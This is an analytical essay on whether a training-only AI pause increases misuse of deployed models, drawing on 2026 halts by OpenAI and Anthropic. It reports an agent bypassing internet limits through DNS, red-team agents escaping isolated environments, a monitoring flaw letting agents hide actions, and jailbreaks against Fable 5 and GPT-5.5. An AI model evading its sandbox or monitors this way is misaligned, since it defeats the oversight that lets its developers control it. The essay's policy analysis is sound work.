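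SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra got the highest score the group had seen on a test of practical virology knowledge, but did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol or worse on two other biology tests. Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra would therefore probably increase hacking more than biological misuse. Supporters of a pause can't assume that a jump in capability would have increased every kind of misuse.

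### When a pause prevents successor misuse

Even if a successor is much more capable, a pause prevents misuse of it only under three conditions:

- The successor would have reached users during the pause.
- Its safeguards would not have offset its added capability.
- No other developer would have supplied the same capability.

Astra shows why the release date matters. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections, and planned to limit Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first. If a pause had begun in August, it would deserve no credit for the weeks that OpenAI was going to wait anyway, or for keeping abilities from criminals who would not have had access to them. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* relays a similar caution from AISI that its results do not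 necessarily reflect what ordinary users can get a model to do. Restricted abilities can still spread later, so a long pause might prevent some misuse that a short one would not.

A pause by one company often fails to meet the condition about other developers. By May 2026, GPT-5.5 had completed as many attacks on "The Last Ones" as the first version of Mythos Preview. If Anthropic alone had paused before building Mythos Preview, criminals who wanted a model that capable would not have had to wait long for one from OpenAI. Comparable open-weight models would have followed some months later.

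In the example with an invented 5 units of successor misuse a year, three assumptions, none of them extreme, together remove 85% of the gain. If the successor would have come out halfway through a one-year pause, S is 2.5. If there is also a 40% chance that another developer would have supplied the same capability at the same time, the expected value falls to 1.5. If better safeguards would have prevented half of the added harm, it falls to 0.75.

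### Whether one cap limits both risks

David Manheim would object to treating misuse as a separate risk with its own conditions. In the 2023 debate on pausing, he argued that misuse risk and general capability are the same thing. He doubted that anyone could build a general AI system powerful enough for serious misuse but too weak to risk an uncontrolled takeoff, in which AI rapidly outgrows human control. If he is right, a pause aimed at misalignment also reduces misuse of successor models, because capping capability limits both dangers.

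Recent evidence gives him some support. AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can manage was doubling every 4.7 months, close to the 4.2 months it derives from METR's results for software tasks in general. Hacking ability therefore seems to grow along with ordinary programming ability. OpenAI also says that Astra's hacking skills could cause severe harm if malicious people used them or if the model used them to take unauthorised actions by itself.

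A critic debating Manheim online replied that misuse and loss of control still require different abilities from an AI system. A misaligned model has to hide what it is doing, while a model working for a criminal can reason openly about how to cause harm. The criminal can also do things the model can't, such as getting a laboratory to make a pathogen the model designed. A model could therefore be very dangerous in the wrong hands well before it could escape human control. The critic also thought Manheim was contradicting himself, because Manheim had described misuse as the nearer danger.

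The critic is right that the dangers can arrive at different times. Astra's results show that capabilities can also improve unevenly, since its hacking improved far more than its performance in biology. But the case for a training pause doesn't depend on Manheim's strong claim. A pause can limit both risks as long as new training increases both, even at different speeds.

The critic's other point is harder for supporters of a broad pause to answer. It is much easier to test whether people can misuse a model than whether the model is misaligned, so governments could ban only the models that fail misuse tests. That would prevent much of the misuse that more capable successors would add, while letting other frontier training continue. Someone concerned only about misuse should probably prefer this narrower ban. To justify a broad pause, supporters also have to argue that tests for misalignment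 aren't good enough to rely on.

### A successor that is harder to misuse

Manheim's argument also leaves out safeguards. A company can make a model more capable and also make it refuse harmful requests more often, so people might misuse it less than the model it replaces. S would then be negative, and a pause would prevent that reduction in misuse.

OpenAI says this is what happened with Astra. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreak attempts seeking hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so Astra let through about a fifth as many (8.5% compared with 41%). If criminals made the same requests of both models and gave up after one attempt, Astra would cause less harm unless each successful request did nearly five times as much damage.

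Persistent criminals would lose much less. Suppose someone tries 20 different jailbreaks and each has an independent 8.5% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is about 83%, compared with almost 100% at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate. A large difference in refusal rates can therefore become a small difference in what determined attackers achieve, although each attempt risks getting their account banned.

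The comparison may also overstate Astra's advantage over earlier models. According to OpenAI's system card, the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests were designed to defeat those models, so they were likely to do badly. OpenAI tried to correct for this by taking half the prompts from an attacker program that it had not used to train Astra. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adjusted their approach over several turns. This is reasonable evidence of progress, but it comes from the company selling the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) likewise describes Astra as much harder to jailbreak than its predecessor.

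Outside testers have also seen safeguards improve. Computer Weekly reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on practically any harmful request, rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. They still got around the safeguards of every system they tested. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that it took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version held up. Six hours of work is almost no obstacle to a gang planning a million-dollar theft, though it is a serious one for someone who wants a quick scam email.

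*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could weigh added capability against added protection. The developer pays a team to get around the safeguards and records how long the team takes to get harmful requests fulfilled. It then adds that time to the time the crime would take and estimates how many would-be criminals would be willing to spend the total. It compares the result with the risk if nobody had the model to find how much risk the model adds. The paper's developer is hypothetical, so the paper doesn't show whether any real model adds an acceptable amount of risk.

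The successor's risk should be compared with that of the older model, which criminals would still have during a pause. Suppose a crime takes 100 hours of work with the old model, including 10 hours spent getting around its safeguards. The successor cuts the other 90 hours to 60, but its safeguards take 50 hours to defeat. The crime now takes 110 hours, so the criminal has no reason to switch. If somebody publishes a jailbreak that works in an hour, the total drops to 61 hours and the successor becomes much more dangerous than the old model. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to keep testing after release and to fix weaknesses, or restrict access, before the risk gets too high.

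A safer successor would also do little about existing misuse if the old model stayed in service, because criminals could go on using it in 100 hours as before. OpenAI may also be able to improve safeguards during a pause. It attributes part of Astra's improvement to new training techniques, which it could try on GPT-5.6 Sol if the pause exempted safety training. The safer-successor objection is strongest if these techniques don't work well on older models and the company would have retired the older model soon after releasing the new one.

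## Halts in 2026 that separated training from deployment

Several halts in 2026 stopped only training or only deployment, so we can check some of these arguments against real events. In June, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from customers. OpenAI paused part of its training in August and again in September. In November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying a training run, holding back new models and limiting their use in research. None of these was an industry-wide pause on training alone, but together they included most of the parts of one.

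### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available, and it announced no halt to training.

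CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic said only that it had to disable the models for everyone to ensure compliance, presumably because it couldn't quickly check the nationality of hundreds of millions of users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they need a way to establish who their users are. With such a system, Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 available to Americans, including any who used it for fraud.

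The government's reasons are poorly documented. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The letter cited national security but gave no details, so most of what we know comes from Anthropic. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Programmers make such requests every day, but attackers could exploit the flaws the model finds.

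Anthropic reviewed a demonstration of the technique and said it had turned up only a few minor flaws, all already known, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop this kind of misuse, because anyone who lost access could get the same result from another model.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying this, and its claim covers only what the demonstration showed. GPT-5.5 might find the same few flaws but still lack some of the capabilities of a jailbroken Fable 5. Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch without finding a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic thought someone would probably find one eventually. Perhaps officials were more worried about a universal jailbreak than about the flaws shown in the demonstration.

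Withdrawing one model can cause leakage in the strict sense, meaning that the withdrawal itself increases harm done with other models. Suppose criminals do 2 units of harm a year with Fable 5, and after its withdrawal most of them switch to other models and do 1.5 units a year there. The leakage rate is then 75%, and the withdrawal prevents only 0.5 units a year. Fable 5 was withdrawn for 19 days before it returned on 1 July with new safeguards, so the withdrawal would have prevented less than 0.03 units in that time. The new safeguards could prevent more than that in the months after its return, but only if they made the model harder to misuse.

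The government could have reduced the leakage by withdrawing every comparable model. Anthropic objected that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt all new deployments by frontier companies. Withdrawing the models would also have taken tools from defenders, who Anthropic says use this level of capability every day to keep systems safe.

The withdrawal shows that leaving deployed models out of a training pause is partly a choice. Anthropic announced within hours of receiving the order that it was removing both models, which it could do because it ran them on servers it controlled. A government could therefore act against misuse of a particular model during a training pause. But this withdrawal left Anthropic free to train successors, so it did nothing about the main danger that a late pause is meant to reduce. It is also not evidence about whether a training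 pause would cause extra misuse, because nobody paused training.

### OpenAI's pause in August

OpenAI's pauses come closer to a training pause that leaves existing models deployed. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company restored limited code execution fairly quickly and then checked the remaining work piece by piece.

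OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It did not announce a halt to pretraining, and its wording does not cover models it was training only for its own research. The company later wrote that the pause "did not halt all research".

Some work stopped for longer. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the company announced the pause on 18 August, while smaller runs tested its safeguards. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it had restarted the large run on 28 August. Many training and evaluation jobs involving Astra also had to wait until the company could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work.

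OpenAI named two reasons for slowing down: the July incident and early evidence that Astra might have Critical hacking abilities. Most of the safeguards it described were meant to protect against its own models rather than against criminals who might misuse them. These safeguards included stronger isolation and a new monitoring system, which examines a model's internal activity each time the model produces a token and sends suspicious cases to automated investigators. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

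This monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. One worry about a pause is that a company would use idle training chips to serve more customers, including criminals. OpenAI needed some computing power for monitoring and for its smaller training runs, but it did not report how much the pause had freed or whether customers received any of it, so the worry remains untested.

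### OpenAI's wider pause in September

The September pause began with an agent that was trying to identify a blogger from biographical clues. It was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that on 20 September, when the agent's searches failed, it looked for a way around this limit and found one through the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. It used DNS to send questions to a public chatbot. After the chatbot correctly answered that Paris is the capital of France, the agent sent 18 more questions.

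OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, but the training run did not stop automatically. Staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model, even though its reward signal had already penalised the behaviour. This is some evidence against Belrose's argument that training tends to remove harmful behaviour that doesn't improve a model's score. One run can't refute the argument, since more training might have removed the behaviour, but a penalty doesn't guarantee good behaviour while training continues.

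The company then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model to produce answers or actions. Taken literally, the announcement might cover a customer asking ChatGPT to search the web.

OpenAI almost certainly meant its internal work. When it described the end of the pause, it said it had resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference" (quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also distinguishes these research settings from those where customers use released models. ChatGPT and the released models behind it therefore probably stayed in service, with their tools. This is an inference from OpenAI's wording, and it doesn't establish exactly which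 versions customers could use.

The internal halt apparently had at least one exception, because OpenAI used teams of agents to look for ways out of its research environments. OpenAI says it used its strongest models for such tests. The agents escaped from isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The Tribune reports that OpenAI fixed the weaknesses the agents found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That count apparently starts with the run on 20 September. OpenAI decided to stop its other work only afterwards, so the halt on that work must have been shorter.

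OpenAI's pause stopped evaluation and internal tool use as well as training, so it covered the kind of test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. It therefore dealt with one of the main weaknesses of a training-only pause while keeping OpenAI's products open to the public.

As the coverage claim predicts, people could presumably have gone on misusing those products during the pause, for example by using ChatGPT to write scam emails. To support the self-defeat claim, critics would need evidence that the pause made fraudsters do more harm, and OpenAI's accounts contain none.

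They do provide a small example of the opposite effect. While testing its defences, OpenAI found that attackers could exploit a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used by much of the web. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a malicious file could have let attackers run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the error in February without knowing it was dangerous, but they released a new version only after OpenAI told them about the flaw. If nobody else would have discovered the danger as soon, work done because of the pause made some misuse less likely, which lowers E in the accounting formula.

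OpenAI's pause probably prevented little misuse of successor models. It lasted only 11 days, and other companies continued, so anyone who wanted a newer model could get one from a competitor. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to the pause.

The effect on misalignment is harder to judge. OpenAI fixed real weaknesses, but it resumed because it had improved its containment and monitoring, which can stop a misaligned model from doing damage without making it aligned. Outsiders also couldn't fully check the repairs. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI had told them it had patched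 every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. Eleven days may be enough to secure a network, but Barnett and Scher think reliable alignment could take decades.

### Anthropic's measures in November

In his second essay on pacing AI, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed five elements for US legislation: risk assessments, independent testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and rules for the pace of frontier development. He presented several measures at Anthropic as first steps towards following this framework voluntarily.

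News reports often merged these measures into a single six-week pause. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described the six weeks as a delay to the model's public release. But Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, connected the delay to pretraining, which comes months before a model is ready for customers. These are different halts with different purposes:

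| What Anthropic limited | What could continue | Main risk | When the limit ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research and the use of existing models | Misalignment and theft of the weights | January at the earliest |
| General release of new frontier models | Training and the use of released models | Misuse by customers | When Anthropic has better misuse classifiers |
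| Use of a new frontier model to improve later models | Research on safety, security and alignment | Recursive self-improvement | 14 days after training |

#### The delay to pretraining

Anthropic moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the company wanted time to protect its weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. It might wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

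In recent months, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that the company had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and was reviewing its training data to improve alignment. Smaller-scale research continued, so the company could still prepare better methods for the delayed run.

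Delaying a training run makes sense as protection against theft because a model has no weights to steal until it is trained. If Anthropic instead trained the model and withheld it from customers, a thief could still take the weights from its servers and run the model without the company's filters. This reason for the delay concerns misuse as much as misalignment, because criminals or foreign governments could use a stolen model to do harm.

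#### The hold on new releases

Reports differ on how many models Anthropic held back. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* says the company paused the general release of new advanced models, and doesn't limit the pause to some of them. Business Today says the company delayed the release of some of its frontier models.

Amodei's sentence, which Johnson quotes, explains the difference. He wrote that Anthropic had paused "the general release of new frontier models (pushing back some model launches)". The pause therefore applied to new frontier models as a class, and "some" refers to the launches it postponed. He did not say how many launches Anthropic postponed or when the pause began. A pause on "general" release could still allow a limited release to selected customers, and Anthropic could presumably still release smaller models below the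 frontier.

The hold did not affect models that Anthropic had already released. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had come out on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches, and Amodei did not announce their withdrawal, so criminals could keep trying to misuse them. The hold could raise S in the accounting formula by preventing misuse of new models, but it did not reduce misuse of existing ones.

Anthropic said it imposed the release hold because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models. It did not have to stop training to prevent this kind of misuse, because customers can't send harmful requests to a model they don't have access to. The hold also had a natural end point, when the filters met Anthropic's standard.

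Holding back one company's model can achieve little if other companies release similar ones. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of its lead. By May, GPT-5.5 had matched the first version of Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated network attack, so the later months of the hold would have prevented less misuse than the earlier ones, at least where criminals could get past GPT-5.5's safeguards.

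A release hold and a training delay can also prevent the same misuse, and supporters should count it only once. Suppose a new model would finish training in May, but the company could not release it until its filters were ready in July. Delaying training by six weeks moves the finish to mid-June, but customers still get the model in July. The delay may have improved the model's alignment and kept its weights out of reach for longer, but it prevented no customer misuse, because the release hold would have kept the model from customers anyway.

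#### The limits on internal use

Withholding new capabilities from the public, as Musk suggested, has the weakness that a company's own staff can keep using the new model. As a step toward addressing this, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security research could begin as soon as Anthropic had approved the model for internal use, according to Business Today.

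This wait applies directly to recursive self-improvement, but it is short. Nolan reports that Amodei wanted a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies could use a much more powerful model to help develop the next one. If a company trained four such models a year, a 14-day wait would keep its newest model out of that research for 56 days in total, and a 90-day wait would keep it out for 360. Companies would still have their older models, and might make up some of the lost time by running experiments in advance.

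Amodei also mentioned a restriction that received less attention: Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited its use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Johnson reports that the company worried about unauthorised actions such as hacking. As in OpenAI's September pause, the danger could arise before any customer had access, so delaying only the public release would not have been enough.

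Anthropic thus used different halts for different risks. It restricted customer access where its misuse filters were inadequate, staff access where a model might act on its own or speed up its successor's development, and training where it needed time for alignment and weight security. This weakens the idea that a training-only pause has failed if it doesn't reduce misuse, because a company can address misuse with a separate measure, as Anthropic did for new models.

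#### How much outsiders can check

Anthropic set these measures for itself. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original date for the training run and will not see the actual start. Anthropic also decides when its safety work is good enough and which research counts as safety rather than capability research. It could call an experiment safety work and run it during the 14 days, even if the results also helped it build a stronger model.

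Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October. The documents for its stock market listing described a delay of more than a month to protect its weights. The critic accepts this as some evidence that the company really moved the date, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. But the disclosure doesn't show how much the delay improved safety.

Embedded evaluators could help. Johnson reports that Anthropic had given METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. But Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not fully provided the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Amodei also promises to stop if he comes to believe that Anthropic can no longer build AI safely, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how Amodei would discover this.

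Amodei does not think voluntary action is enough. He wants regulators to have the power to stop the training or deployment of models that fail safety requirements. He considers a pause on AI development infeasible and undesirable, but these halts would apply only to particular models, and companies that met the standard could continue. According to Johnson, he prefers this approach to limiting the computing power available for AI research because it rewards companies for building safer technology.

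In its complaint about the June directive, Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted them to do so through a clear legal process based on technical facts. Whether officials would have withdrawn Fable 5 under such a process depends on evidence they did not include in their letter.

### Whether misuse rose during the halts

To test the self-defeat claim, we would need to know how much misuse occurred before and during each training pause. Neither OpenAI's August announcement nor Anthropic's June statement contains such figures. In September, Anthropic published a report on misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes serious crimes, including an operation that hit about 50 organisations and another that used more than 4,700 AI personas on dating apps.

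But these cases can't show whether misuse rose or fell when somebody halted training or deployment. As The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic CEO wants AI companies to slow model development* (2026) explains, Anthropic selected its most notable and novel cases rather than surveying all activity on Claude. Anthropic could publish twice as many cases next year because misuse had doubled, or because its investigators had become better at finding it. The cases are still good evidence that deployed models enable serious misuse, which is the first step of the leakage argument.

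To estimate how a pause affects misuse, we would need to count cases before and during it at both the paused company and a similar one that kept training, because misuse may be rising anyway. Suppose the paused company detects 1,000 cases of fraud a week before its pause and 1,150 during it, while cases at the other company rise by 10%, from 800 to 880. We would then expect about 1,100 cases at the paused company without a pause. Only the other 50 might be due to the pause, and even some of those could come from better detection or from criminals switching between companies.

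The halts of 2026 were also too short to test most of the ways a pause could make misuse worse. Open models take months to catch up with the frontier, and attackers may need months to exploit a model that stays in service longer than planned. Rare disasters are even harder to study. If existing models create a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance during an 11-day pause is about 1 in 33,000, so 11 days without a catastrophe provides almost no evidence about that danger.

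The timing of Anthropic's pretraining delay also makes its effect on misuse hard to measure. A model that starts pretraining in January instead of November will reach customers months later, if at all, so any misuse the delay prevents would have occurred in the weeks after the original release date. A count of misuse between November and January would not capture it. To measure the effect, Anthropic would have to disclose the planned release date and compare misuse from that date with misuse after the actual release, allowing for models that competitors released in the meantime.

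## Comparing a late pause with an earlier one and a wider one

Misuse of existing models happens with or without a training-only pause, so it doesn't affect the comparison between that pause and no pause. But governments could also have paused training earlier, which would have stopped companies from building the strongest models now in use. Or they could restrict the use of deployed models as well as training, which would make those models harder for criminals to access. A late training-only pause allows more misuse than either of these alternatives, so the worry about continued deployment is justified when we compare it with them.

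### Four policies compared

Suppose people already use level-one models, which give criminals a little help, mostly with scams. Level-two models come next and give attackers serious help, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws. Level-three models would bring most of the danger of misalignment.

Without a pause, companies train and release all of these models. A pause at level one stops them from training level-two models. A pause at level two lets them release level-two models but not train level-three models. The last policy also pauses training at level two, but only vetted customers can use level-two models. Level-one models stay public.

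The table covers one year and assumes that every model a policy allows is available for the whole year. The numbers are invented. Total harm with no pause and with a pause at level two is the same as in the earlier example.

| Invented units over one year | No pause | Pause at level one | Pause at level two | Pause at level two, restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of level-one models | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
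| Misuse of level-two models | 6 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Misuse of level-three models | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misalignment | 40 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Total harm | 55 | 9 | 20 | 16 |
| Benefits of use | 45 | 20 | 30 | 27 |
| Benefits minus harm | −10 | 11 | 10 | 11 |

During a pause at level two, criminals do 10 units of harm with deployed models. None of this harm counts against the pause if the alternative is no pause. If the alternative is a pause at level one, 6 units count against it because the level-two models would not exist. If the alternative is restricted access, 4 units count against it.

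Misuse of level-two models counts as successor misuse when deciding whether to pause at level one, but as existing misuse when deciding whether to pause at level two. A critic who points to crimes committed with level-two models during a late pause therefore has a good argument for pausing earlier or restricting access, but not for training level three.

Restricting customers leaves misalignment at 10 units in the table, because the company's own staff keep using the level-two models.

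The three pauses are almost equal, so small changes in the numbers would change their order. Not pausing does badly only because of the 40 units of misalignment harm. If that estimate were 15 and the others stayed the same, not pausing would rank first, with a net benefit of 15.

The table also leaves out what researchers learn during the year, which is the main reason to pause late. Suppose that without further research, introducing level three after the pause would cause 30 units of misalignment harm. Research on level-two models would cut this to 20, while research on level-one models would cut it only to 27. With these reductions, the early pause at level one scores 14, the late pause at level two scores 20, and the pause with restricted access scores 21. If level-one models were just as useful for research, the early pause would also score 21. Belrose's objection in *AI pause will likely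 backfire* that an early pause leaves researchers with weak models to study therefore matters a lot when choosing between an early and a late pause.

But researchers can study a model that the public can't use. The value of level-two models for safety research is a reason to train them before pausing, and doesn't by itself justify selling them to everyone.

### When to pause

In mid-2026, Katja Grace argued for pausing as soon as possible. Many people would rather wait until the last safe moment, so that researchers have the best models to study. Grace doubts that anyone can time a pause that precisely, because a pause takes time to arrange and AI keeps advancing in the meantime. Nobody can tell how dangerous the newest models are, so she thinks that waiting until we are confident they are dangerous would mean starting far too late. She also expects a first pause to make later ones easier,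 because governments would already have the machinery and the public would have seen them use it.

The delay matters a lot if models improve quickly. If level two arrives a year after level one, level three a year after that, and a pause takes two years to arrange, a government that starts work at level one will pause at level three. Even someone who thinks level two is the ideal time to pause should want preparations to start now.

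One reader replied that the US government had just forced Anthropic to withdraw two models within hours, so it could presumably stop training at the big American companies quickly too. That seems right for a crude domestic halt, though the order applied to one company's products and didn't restrict its training. A lasting pause would also need China's agreement and a way to check that both sides had stopped. Another reader expected the first negotiations to fail and any eventual agreement to take effect two years after governments signed it.

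In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Michael Dickens (2026) adds that the temptation to continue grows as the technology becomes more valuable. He defines human-level AI as AI that can do most jobs at least as well as skilled people, and he expects intense lobbying against a pause once companies can sell it. He also thinks such models would speed up capability research more than safety research, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure.

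Another of Dickens's arguments supports Barnett and Scher's warning that widely available models could make a pause harder to enforce. Inspectors have a fair chance of finding the people building better AI if the work takes a team of PhDs, but much less if one person in a garage can do it with the latest model. Dickens acknowledges that job losses might turn the public against AI strongly enough to make a late pause easier. He hopes they will, but doesn't think we should count on it.

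An early pause leaves the weakest models in public use, so it has the smallest coverage gap. Grace's proposal came too late for that. GPT-5.5 had already completed a full attack on AISI's simulated company network, so even an immediate halt would have left something like a level-two model in service. Grace also didn't specify whether her pause would cover deployment, and some readers complained that they couldn't tell what "pause now" meant. *We're not ready*, another essay on pausing, shows why the scope matters. It favors a worldwide pause now but is less sure that a partial pause would be good.

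#### Waiting for a sign of danger

In the 2023 debate, an anonymous researcher at a major AI company argued for *conditional pauses*, which Scott Alexander discusses in his Astral Codex Ten overview. Companies would keep improving a model until it reached a set level of danger in standard tests, then stop until they could show that the risk would not materialise. One possible trigger was a model completing, with 80% reliability, 80% of the subtasks needed to survive and copy itself without human help.

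The researcher thought this proposal would win wider support than a blanket ban, partly because nobody would have to give up anything they were already doing. That implies that models below the threshold would stay in service. The researcher counted their use as an advantage, since companies would learn how people misuse powerful models by watching it happen. Restricting access would reduce what companies learn this way, although they learn it partly through harm to victims.

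The choice of trigger determines what happens at level two. A test for self-copying might let a level-two model through, because a model can be very useful to hackers without being able to survive on its own. The company would release it, and people would keep misusing it during any later pause. A test for hacking ability could catch the same model before release. People who support conditional pauses because they worry about misalignment should therefore check whether their trigger also covers misuse.

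GovAI's scheme also starts when a model fails tests, but it covers release and other developers' similar models too. Jonas Schuett, who co-wrote the scheme, suggests in Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?* that developers could use the same outside auditor, whose contracts would require them to pause, as a step towards government enforcement. If this worked, a level-two model and its competitors' equivalents would stay in the laboratory.

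All of this depends on the tests. In one of his models, Bostrom assumes that a system fails a safety test with a probability equal to its chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 20% chance of catastrophe passes four tests out of five, and one with a 10% chance passes nine out of ten. Such tests can identify a terrible system but can hardly distinguish between these two. Real tests may be better or worse, but a conditional pause should start at a level of risk well below what would be intolerable.

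#### Going fast, then slowing down

Bostrom sums up his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He suggests moving quickly towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as broadly capable as a person, then being ready to slow down before using it widely. He stresses that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

His reason is that safety research should speed up once researchers have the real system. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months while they probe the system and use it in their research, then fast progress for perhaps another year before the easy problems run out. In many of his scenarios, the best pause once the system exists lasts from a few months to a few years. He sometimes finds it best to reach that stage sooner than we otherwise would, in one example launching AGI after 1.3 years instead of five.

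The pause in Bostrom's model comes between building a system and deploying it at scale, so the new system stays out of general use. This is closer to a release hold than to a training-only pause, and closer to the example's restricted access than to its ordinary pause at level two. Bostrom's model therefore doesn't support leaving the strongest AI models on public sale.

But the models released on the way to AGI would presumably stay in use, and his concern about prolonged exposure applies to them. Going faster at the start would also give banks and software companies less time to prepare for each new model.

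### Limiting what people can do with deployed models

Once companies have released level-two models, it is too late to pause at level one. A government that has paused training can still decide separately whether to restrict access to those models. Restricting access is worthwhile only if it prevents enough misuse to outweigh the useful work it stops. In the example, it prevents 4 units of misuse and gives up 3 units of benefits, so it is narrowly worthwhile.

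*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how Anthropic used two kinds of restriction in June 2026, vetted access and narrower functions. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. It released the same model to the public as Fable 5, with filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. The government's order later led Anthropic to withdraw both models.

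Vetted access preserves much of the defensive value, because the people who most need to find software flaws can keep using the strongest model. But the list of vetted users always leaves out some defenders. Perez notes that Anthropic's programme for defenders had roughly fifty partner organisations when it began in April. Small hospitals and volunteers who maintain free software also have flaws to fix, and criminals may attack them because they have less protection.

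Restricting a model's functions lets far more people keep using it for ordinary work, but it is hard to remove only the dangerous abilities. In *AI #173*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that nobody can cleanly separate attack from defence in programming, because a model that can write secure code can also recognise insecure code. He said the fix the government wanted for Fable 5 was impossible without removing much of the model's ability to code. Anthropic then trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated jailbreak, and the model returned, so he was too pessimistic about that jailbreak. His general point still stands, because an attacker can still ask for the same help in another way.

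Withdrawing a deployed model stops the most misuse, but everyone who depends on it loses it at once. Holding a model back before release, as Anthropic did in November, is less disruptive because nobody has built a business around it yet.

In *What's in a Pause?*, Manheim proposed sorting future models into those that governments ban, those that need approval and those that companies can deploy without it. Under this scheme, a level-two model would probably need approval, perhaps with different rules for a bank's security team than for an anonymous new account.

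#### When users can switch

Criminals and ordinary users can both switch to other models. Suppose a rival releases a model similar to the restricted one. Criminals recover 3 of the 4 units of misuse that the restriction had prevented, while ordinary users recover only 1 of the 3 units of benefit they had lost. The restriction now prevents 1 unit of misuse and deprives ordinary users of 2 units of benefit, so it does slightly more harm than good. Criminals may well switch more easily, because a bank, unlike a fraudster, has to check a new model's security and legal terms before using it.

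Published weights make substitution permanent. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that turned out to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. Its distributors eventually removed it, but copies still circulate widely. If a developer publishes the weights of a level-two model, governments can punish people who misuse it and make it harder to find, but they can't undo the release. Limits on open release therefore have to be in place before the weights are published. A training-only pause that lets companies publish the weights of models they have already trained could allow much more misuse during the pause and after it.

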